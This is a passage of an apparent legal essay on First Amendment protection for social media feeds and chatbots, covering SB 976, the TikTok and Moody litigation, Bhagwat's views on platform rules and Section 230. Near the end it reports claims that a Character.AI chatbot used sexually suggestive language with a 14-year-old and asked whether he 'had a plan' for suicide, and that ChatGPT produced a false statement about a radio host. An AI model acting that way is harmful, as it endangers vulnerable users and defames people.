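State courts have started to use the exception. In October 2024 Illinois, along with thirteen other states, sued TikTok under consumer protection and related laws. Illinois alleged that the recommendation system behind TikTok's "For You" page encourages excessive use and that the company misled the public about this. TikTok replied that its recommendations are protected speech. In June 2025 an Illinois trial judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that *Moody* had "explicitly excluded" the kind of claim the state was making. Judges in New York and North Carolina reasoned similarly, according to Zhao. Some other courts relied on different grounds, for example that features such as endless scrolling cause harm regardless of what the videos contain.

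Zhao proposes a test based on how engineers build such systems. Engineers choose the data the model receives and the objective, meaning the quantity that training is supposed to increase. The data can describe the videos, including their length and subject, or only how people have interacted with them. Illinois alleges that TikTok's model uses only interaction data and that TikTok trained it to maximize engagement. If that is true, Zhao argues, the company has no way to express a preference about content through the rankings.

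The Illinois judge did not decide whether the state's claim is true, because a court considering a request to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are correct. In later litigation in California, TikTok presented evidence that it removes videos that break its guidelines before its recommendation system chooses among the rest. Given that evidence, Illinois would need to persuade a court to consider the ranking separately from the removals.

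### California's law on children's feeds

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, or SB 976, in 2024. It bars services from showing users they know are minors a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user, unless a parent consents. Minors can still search for videos and see posts from creators they follow. If a parent consents to a personalized feed, the service must still limit the child to an hour a day unless the parent changes the setting.

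NetChoice, a trade association, challenged the law first. In Judge Ryan Nelson's (2025) opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block the rules on personalized feeds. The court thought that some feeds express a platform's own message while others reflect "users' revealed preferences to them," and that a judge would have to examine each company's system to tell them apart, so NetChoice could not make that case for its members. The court also rejected the facial challenge to these rules, without deciding which feeds the First Amendment protects.

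Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately and submitted evidence about their own systems. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block the rules on August 5, 2026 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He divided each system into two stages. The company first removes, labels or demotes posts that violate its written standards. It then uses data about each user to predict which of the remaining posts will interest that person. Meta, for instance, estimates how likely the user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into one score.

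Davila accepted that the first stage is expressive and that laws interfering with it raise the same concerns as *Tornillo*. At least on this point, the majority's reasoning in *Moody*, whether or not it is dicta, influenced a judge who ruled against the platforms. But he called the second stage "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a company can show someone a series of cat videos without deciding that cats are good, because it has decided to show whatever the data indicate that person will find interesting.

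The companies pointed out that their employees set the goals and supervise the systems. Davila answered that human involvement cannot make a non-expressive message expressive. Meta also argued that the footnote in *Moody* could not apply to Facebook, because Facebook's feed includes moderation. Davila thought Meta was reading the decision too broadly, since moderating some posts does not make every part of a feed expressive.

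In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Clay Calvert (2026) criticizes both the reading of *Moody* and the result. He argues that programmers make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what will interest them, and that the main feeds inseparably mix this choice with the company's values. He also doubts that constitutional protection should depend on whether an activity has a "moral valence," which Davila says moderation has and personalization lacks.

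Calvert is right that the First Amendment can protect an editorial choice that involves no moral judgment, such as a newspaper editor's choice of the funniest cartoon. But Davila did not need the moral test. His better argument is that the companies give the software the same instruction whatever the videos contain. SB 976 also fits Davila's division into stages fairly well, since it leaves companies free to exclude or demote what they dislike. They could even choose videos for all minors by their own standards, provided they did not use information about individual users.

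The weakest part of the ruling concerns the scores. Someone at Meta must decide how much a predicted comment counts compared with a predicted "like." Giving comments more weight would probably favor posts that start arguments, which would change the feed even though nobody had judged any post. This is the best evidence for Bhagwat's claim about deliberate choices. It deserves a fuller response than Davila's, which was that pursuing engagement is not expressive in itself. Davila's approach also differs from Zhao's. The systems Davila described take account of the topic and length of the videos a user has finished, which is information about content, so the same feeds might count as expressive under Zhao's test.

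Davila described his decision as preliminary and said further evidence could change the outcome. The three companies are appealing to the Ninth Circuit, according to Calvert. Later in August, Davila declined to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, as reported in MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

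### Asking what a law does to users

Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein think courts should rely less on whether platforms are editors. In the introduction to their article "Beyond the Editorial Analogy," which Volokh (2025) reprinted in *Journal of Free Speech Law*, they call the comparison with editors the simplest path to the conventional view that the First Amendment would protect most platform operations even without Section 230. According to The Regulatory Review, they consider only the order returning the cases to the lower courts binding, so judges can still use a different approach. They want courts to examine how a particular rule affects the speech of platforms, users and the wider public.

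Under this approach, Texas's law would still be vulnerable, because users would see posts that platforms now remove for their benefit. A court would analyze the California case quite differently. Davila treated minors' right to receive information as a secondary argument and rejected it partly because minors can still search. But YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and search doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Under Langvardt and Rozenshtein's method, a court would have to treat minors' lost access to information as a central issue and weigh it against whatever they gain from less compulsive use.

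Bhagwat objects to letting the state decide what information is "beneficial to" citizens, and a test that weighs effects gives judges and legislators more freedom to make that decision. His objection is strongest when a law singles out an opinion or a subject. SB 976 does neither, and it lets a parent restore the personalized feed.

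## What could governments still regulate, and what follows for AI systems?

Bhagwat does not think social media should be above the law, but in his last chapter he starts from a presumption against new rules aimed specifically at platforms. He distrusts officials' motives and thinks the industry changes faster than legislatures can follow. TikTok was unknown in 2016, and within a few years it was the most popular platform among teenagers. Complying with new rules also costs money, which makes it harder for small companies to challenge the big ones. His account of editorial rights gives fairly specific conditions for overcoming this presumption.

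### Six rules for one platform

Suppose a platform called Lantern has 80 million American users. It ranks their posts in a feed and removes hate speech and medical falsehoods under its own written rules. A legislature is considering six laws to regulate it. Some would burden Lantern's positive right to include lawful content, and others would burden its negative right to exclude content.

| Proposed law | Right burdened | Bhagwat's verdict | His conditions |
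|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lawful falsehoods | Positive | Unconstitutional as a general rule | A narrow ban on clearly false and clearly harmful claims, such as lies about voting rules, might survive |
| Treat all viewpoints alike | Negative | Unconstitutional for feeds | None would save it, though email and direct messages may differ |
| Label false vaccine claims | Both | Suspect, but possible | A serious and urgent problem, a provably false claim, a provably true label, and freedom to attribute the label to the government |
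| Show where and when to vote | Negative | Probably constitutional | Factual, modest in quantity and close to an election, with freedom to disclaim it |
| Disclose moderation practices | Negative | Probably constitutional | No serious burden on moderation |
| Offer an internal appeal for removed posts | Negative, in effect | Inclined to allow it | No elaborate explanations, and room for small platforms to object |

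The ban on falsehoods fails because the First Amendment protects most lies, and a government cannot order a company to suppress speech that the government could not suppress itself. In his chapter on gatekeepers, Bhagwat also rejects attempts to do this indirectly by withdrawing Section 230's protection for health disinformation. Governments have more power over speech that the Constitution does not protect. They could require Lantern to take down false advertising or incitement to violence once someone had notified it.

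The viewpoint rule is essentially Texas's HB 20. Such rules appeal mainly to conservatives, but Bhagwat notes that Erwin Chemerinsky, the progressive dean of Berkeley's law school, once co-wrote a similar proposal. Bhagwat is also very skeptical of laws that protect only some users' accounts, such as Florida's, which protected politicians. Legislators tend to protect people they agree with, and a platform that cannot suspend repeat offenders has trouble enforcing any of its rules.

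A warning label interferes with Lantern less than a ban does, since the post stays up and Lantern still decides how prominently to show it. Bhagwat wants proof that the claim is false because officials may choose which claims to label for political reasons. A post saying that a vaccine contains a tracking chip would meet his test if the rumor were doing serious harm. The test probably would not cover a post saying that healthy teenagers don't need the vaccine, because that claim depends partly on how people weigh small risks. Many misleading posts also depend on such judgments, or just describe one person's bad experience, so a law that satisfied Bhagwat would leave them unlabeled.

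One odd result of Bhagwat's line between facts and ideology is that the state could make Lantern display the address of a polling place but not a message encouraging people to vote, even if the two took up the same space. He reasons that the government can promote its views through its own channels. To support his limit on the quantity of required content, he cites a 2019 decision by the Ninth Circuit, which rejected San Francisco's warning on advertisements for sugary drinks because the warning was so large that it drowned out the advertisement.

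Bhagwat is more accepting of disclosure requirements than some of his allies. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that duties to explain moderation policies impose substantial First Amendment burdens and that courts should presume them unconstitutional. Bhagwat cites this objection in a footnote and calls it disputed, but doesn't answer it. How serious the objection is depends on what Lantern must disclose. Publishing its existing rules would be a small burden, but publishing the exact settings of its filters would help spammers avoid them, and officials could use the information to press for different settings.

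### Should users be able to appeal?

Bhagwat finds appeals a much harder question, and calls weighing the considerations "a conundrum." A right to notice and review would catch some mistakes, which Mark Zuckerberg has admitted are very common. It would also treat users with respect even when they lost. But Bhagwat compares it to a law requiring newspapers to give readers a long explanation for every letter to the editor they reject. Many newspapers would stop printing letters. He also quotes a Supreme Court statement that a law would be unconstitutional if it exposed the editorial process to examination "merely to satisfy curiosity" or for some general public interest.

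Platforms also moderate far more content than newspapers do. Facebook reportedly reviews three million flagged items a day, and YouTube told the Fifth Circuit that it had removed more than a billion comments in three months of 2020.

At this scale, the number of staff a platform needs depends heavily on the type of procedure. If Lantern removed a million posts a day and an employee spent one minute explaining each removal, it would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. If it sent automatic notices instead, users appealed 2 percent of removals, and each appeal took six minutes to review, it would need 250. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bhagwat could accept a right of appeal while opposing a duty to give elaborate explanations.

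In the end, Bhagwat sees "no fundamental objection" to a federal law requiring platforms to have an internal review system. He reasons that platforms differ from newspapers because users expect their posts to appear and many small businesses depend on the platforms. As evidence that appeals are workable, he cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to offer an internal appeal and then lets users go to an outside dispute body. He would not copy the outside review because he thinks it could overwhelm smaller companies.

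The European law is weak evidence, since Bhagwat cites the duty but gives no figures on what compliance costs or whether platforms now moderate less. Meta's practice is stronger evidence, because it already notifies users when it removes their posts and offers appeals for most types of violation, while still moderating heavily. That shows a very rich company can afford appeals. Bhagwat's proposal doesn't assume much more than that, because he would let smaller platforms challenge the law as applied to them.

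### Laws that apply to everyone

Bhagwat would leave much of the remaining regulation to general law. Antitrust law, for example, could stop a company from using its dominance in one kind of social media to gain an unfair advantage in another. He also treats a platform's terms of service as a contract, under which users provide their data and attention in exchange for the service. If Lantern removed a post that its terms allowed, the user could sue.

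Bhagwat admits that the remedy is unclear, since users have paid no money, and suggests that judges might issue injunctions. An order to restore a post would force Lantern to carry it, although Lantern would have little ground to object if it had promised to do so. But Lantern could rewrite its terms to promise nothing. Bhagwat thinks courts could strike down grossly unfair terms, but judges would then be deciding which moderation policies are fair, which is close to the power he wants to deny legislators.

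Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, covers harm from a product's design. Bhagwat's example is a lawsuit over Snapchat's "Speed Filter," which displayed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 did not block the case because the claim concerned a feature Snapchat had built rather than content its users had posted.

Bhagwat is drawn to a proposal on children's use of social media by Katharine Silbaugh, a law professor, and her former student Adi Caplan-Bicker. Parents would record their decisions in a central registry, and platforms would have to respect them. A parent could block social media altogether or just set a curfew. Bhagwat considers it essential that the government would not single out any content as harmful. He doubts that parents should have full control over children older than 16, and he worries that some parents would cut LGBTQ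 teenagers off from online support.

Bhagwat also supports a federal privacy law with rights to see and correct personal data, but doubts that people would use those rights much. Ella Corren's study of requests under California's privacy law found that three-quarters of large firms received fewer than 10,000 requests in 2020, equal to less than 0.1 percent of the number of people whose data they held.

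### A narrow change to Section 230

Bhagwat would make one significant exception to his presumption against new platform laws. In 2020, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, counted about 9,500 websites dedicated to extremely harmful material, mainly intimate images shared without consent. The people who post the images are often anonymous, and Section 230 protects the sites, so victims often have nobody to sue.

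Citron proposes removing immunity from sites that purposely invite or retain stalking, harassment or invasions of intimate privacy, if they know or have "reason to believe" that the material is of that kind. Bhagwat supports this, but he worries that the words "reason to believe" might lead a cautious company to delete anything that someone complained about. Platforms already routinely remove lawful material after copyright complaints. After Congress withdrew immunity for sex trafficking in 2018, they banned content even distantly related to sex work, with no significant effect on trafficking. Bhagwat accepts some excessive removals here because Citron's category is narrow and the harm to victims, mostly women and girls, is severe.

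He also urges Congress to consider a 2024 bill, the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, that would give platforms immunity only if they take reasonable steps against such abuse, including pornographic deepfakes. A company that took those steps would not be liable for occasional mistakes. Congress took a more direct approach in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and does not change Section 230.

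### *Anderson v. TikTok*

The platforms' victory in *Moody* may have weakened their immunity under Section 230. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a "blackout challenge" that encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of it to her. A federal trial court relied on Section 230 to dismiss her mother's lawsuit. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an article in a University of Maine law journal, explains that the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the mid-Atlantic states, reversed that decision in August 2024.

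The Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 covers information from others. Because *Moody* had described a platform's curation as the platform's own expression, the court concluded that a recommendation is TikTok's speech, even if a user made the video, and that the statute does not protect TikTok from liability for it.

This reasoning has some appeal because it stops a company from calling the same feed its own speech in one court and other people's speech in another. But it does not follow from *Moody* alone, because the First Amendment and Section 230 can both protect the same choice. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, yet each letter is still the work of its writer. Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that make choices about other people's material. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* argues that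 a recommendation is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects whether or not software produced it, and that Section 230 should cover it too.

Bhagwat reports the Third Circuit's decision in his last chapter and says the law is "very much in flux," but he doesn't say there whether the decision was right. Other courts have disagreed with the Third Circuit. In *M.P. v. Meta*, decided in 2025, the Fourth Circuit considered claims that Facebook's algorithm had directed Dylann Roof to white supremacist material before he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court held that Section 230 made Meta immune (Walker 2026). Even under the Third Circuit's approach, a plaintiff still has to prove that the recommendation was unlawful and caused the harm, and the company can raise the First Amendment as a defense.

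### From feeds to chatbots

A chatbot generates new text rather than selecting posts that other people have written, which reopens the question of who is speaking. Bhagwat does not appear to have published a view on chatbots, so any account of what his reasons imply for them is an inference.

Bhagwat's point about design applies easily to chatbots. The company behind a chatbot selects its training material and limits what it will produce. One company might allow crude political satire and another forbid it, much as platforms differ over nudity. His distrust of officials also applies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that a government could ban chatbots that criticize it if chatbot output had no constitutional protection. Bhagwat's objection to letting the state decide what information is good for citizens supports protecting readers as well as publishers,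 so it would also cover someone who asks a chatbot about abortion or gun control.

But part of Bhagwat's case against bans on lawful content depends on the harm to users whose posts are removed. If a state prohibited chatbots from making a certain claim, the person asking would be denied an answer, but no user's post would be removed. Bhagwat also values platforms because they let ordinary people take part in public debate, and a private exchange with a chatbot does this only if the person later uses its output in that debate.

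The lack of an outside author makes the companies' position stronger in one respect. Bhagwat tolerates some mandatory notices on platforms because a feed already consists mostly of other people's material. A chatbot's answer is a single text from one source, so if a state required a particular sentence about vaccines in every relevant answer, users would probably take it for the company's own advice. A requirement to show polling place hours in a box beside the chat window would be much easier to defend.

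### Is the output anyone's speech?

In TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), Corbin Barthold extends *Moody* to AI companies' choices of training data, guardrails and alignment objectives (the behavior developers try to instill). He also relies on users' right to receive information.

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. He argues that a system like ChatGPT can produce almost any opinion, including many that neither its developer nor its user holds, so its output is not a communication from anyone with constitutional rights. He compares AI systems to loudspeakers and other tools for speech, which the First Amendment still protects, but less strictly. This would give legislators more room to regulate dangerous or deceptive output.

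Barthold's argument is strongest for rules that a company has deliberately made. If a developer trains its chatbot not to praise terrorist groups and a state orders the developer to treat all viewpoints equally, the state is overriding a decision about content, as Texas tried to do with Facebook. Salib's argument works better when nobody chose the output. If the same chatbot gives someone instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a law penalizing the company does not override any editorial decision, because the developer had also tried to prevent that output.

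Most answers fall between these examples. A company may train its chatbot to be helpful and accurate without considering a particular question about tax policy. Justice Barrett's doubt about leaving the meaning of "hateful" to a language model applies here too, because the developer sets a general goal and the model supplies the content.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first court to consider the question did not decide it. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. One of the app's chatbots had allegedly used sexually suggestive language and asked whether he "had a plan" for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*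 reports that the defendants compared the app's characters to video game characters and to people on social media, because courts have protected interactions with both.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at all, and she let most of the case continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, stresses that the main rights at issue belonged to the users, and that the case did not concern a company's editorial choices about other people's posts. This limits how much *Moody* could have helped the company.

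The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. That article also discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued over a false statement ChatGPT produced about him. He lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because he could not show negligence or "actual malice," which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, but the court did not decide whether ChatGPT's output was protected speech.

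Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected. But defamation, incitement and true threats would remain unlawful whether a person or a chatbot produced the words, as AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* points out. Section 230 would probably give a chatbot company less immunity than it gives Facebook, because the company's own system generates the text.

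Bhagwat's support for ordinary tort law suggests he would allow some claims like Garcia's, though design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in Snapchat's speed filter. A court could decide that an app for teenagers needs an age check, or must interrupt a conversation about suicide with a crisis line number, without prohibiting any idea. But if the claim is that a character was too affectionate or too gloomy, the court has to judge the character's words, and the company's First Amendment defense becomes much stronger.
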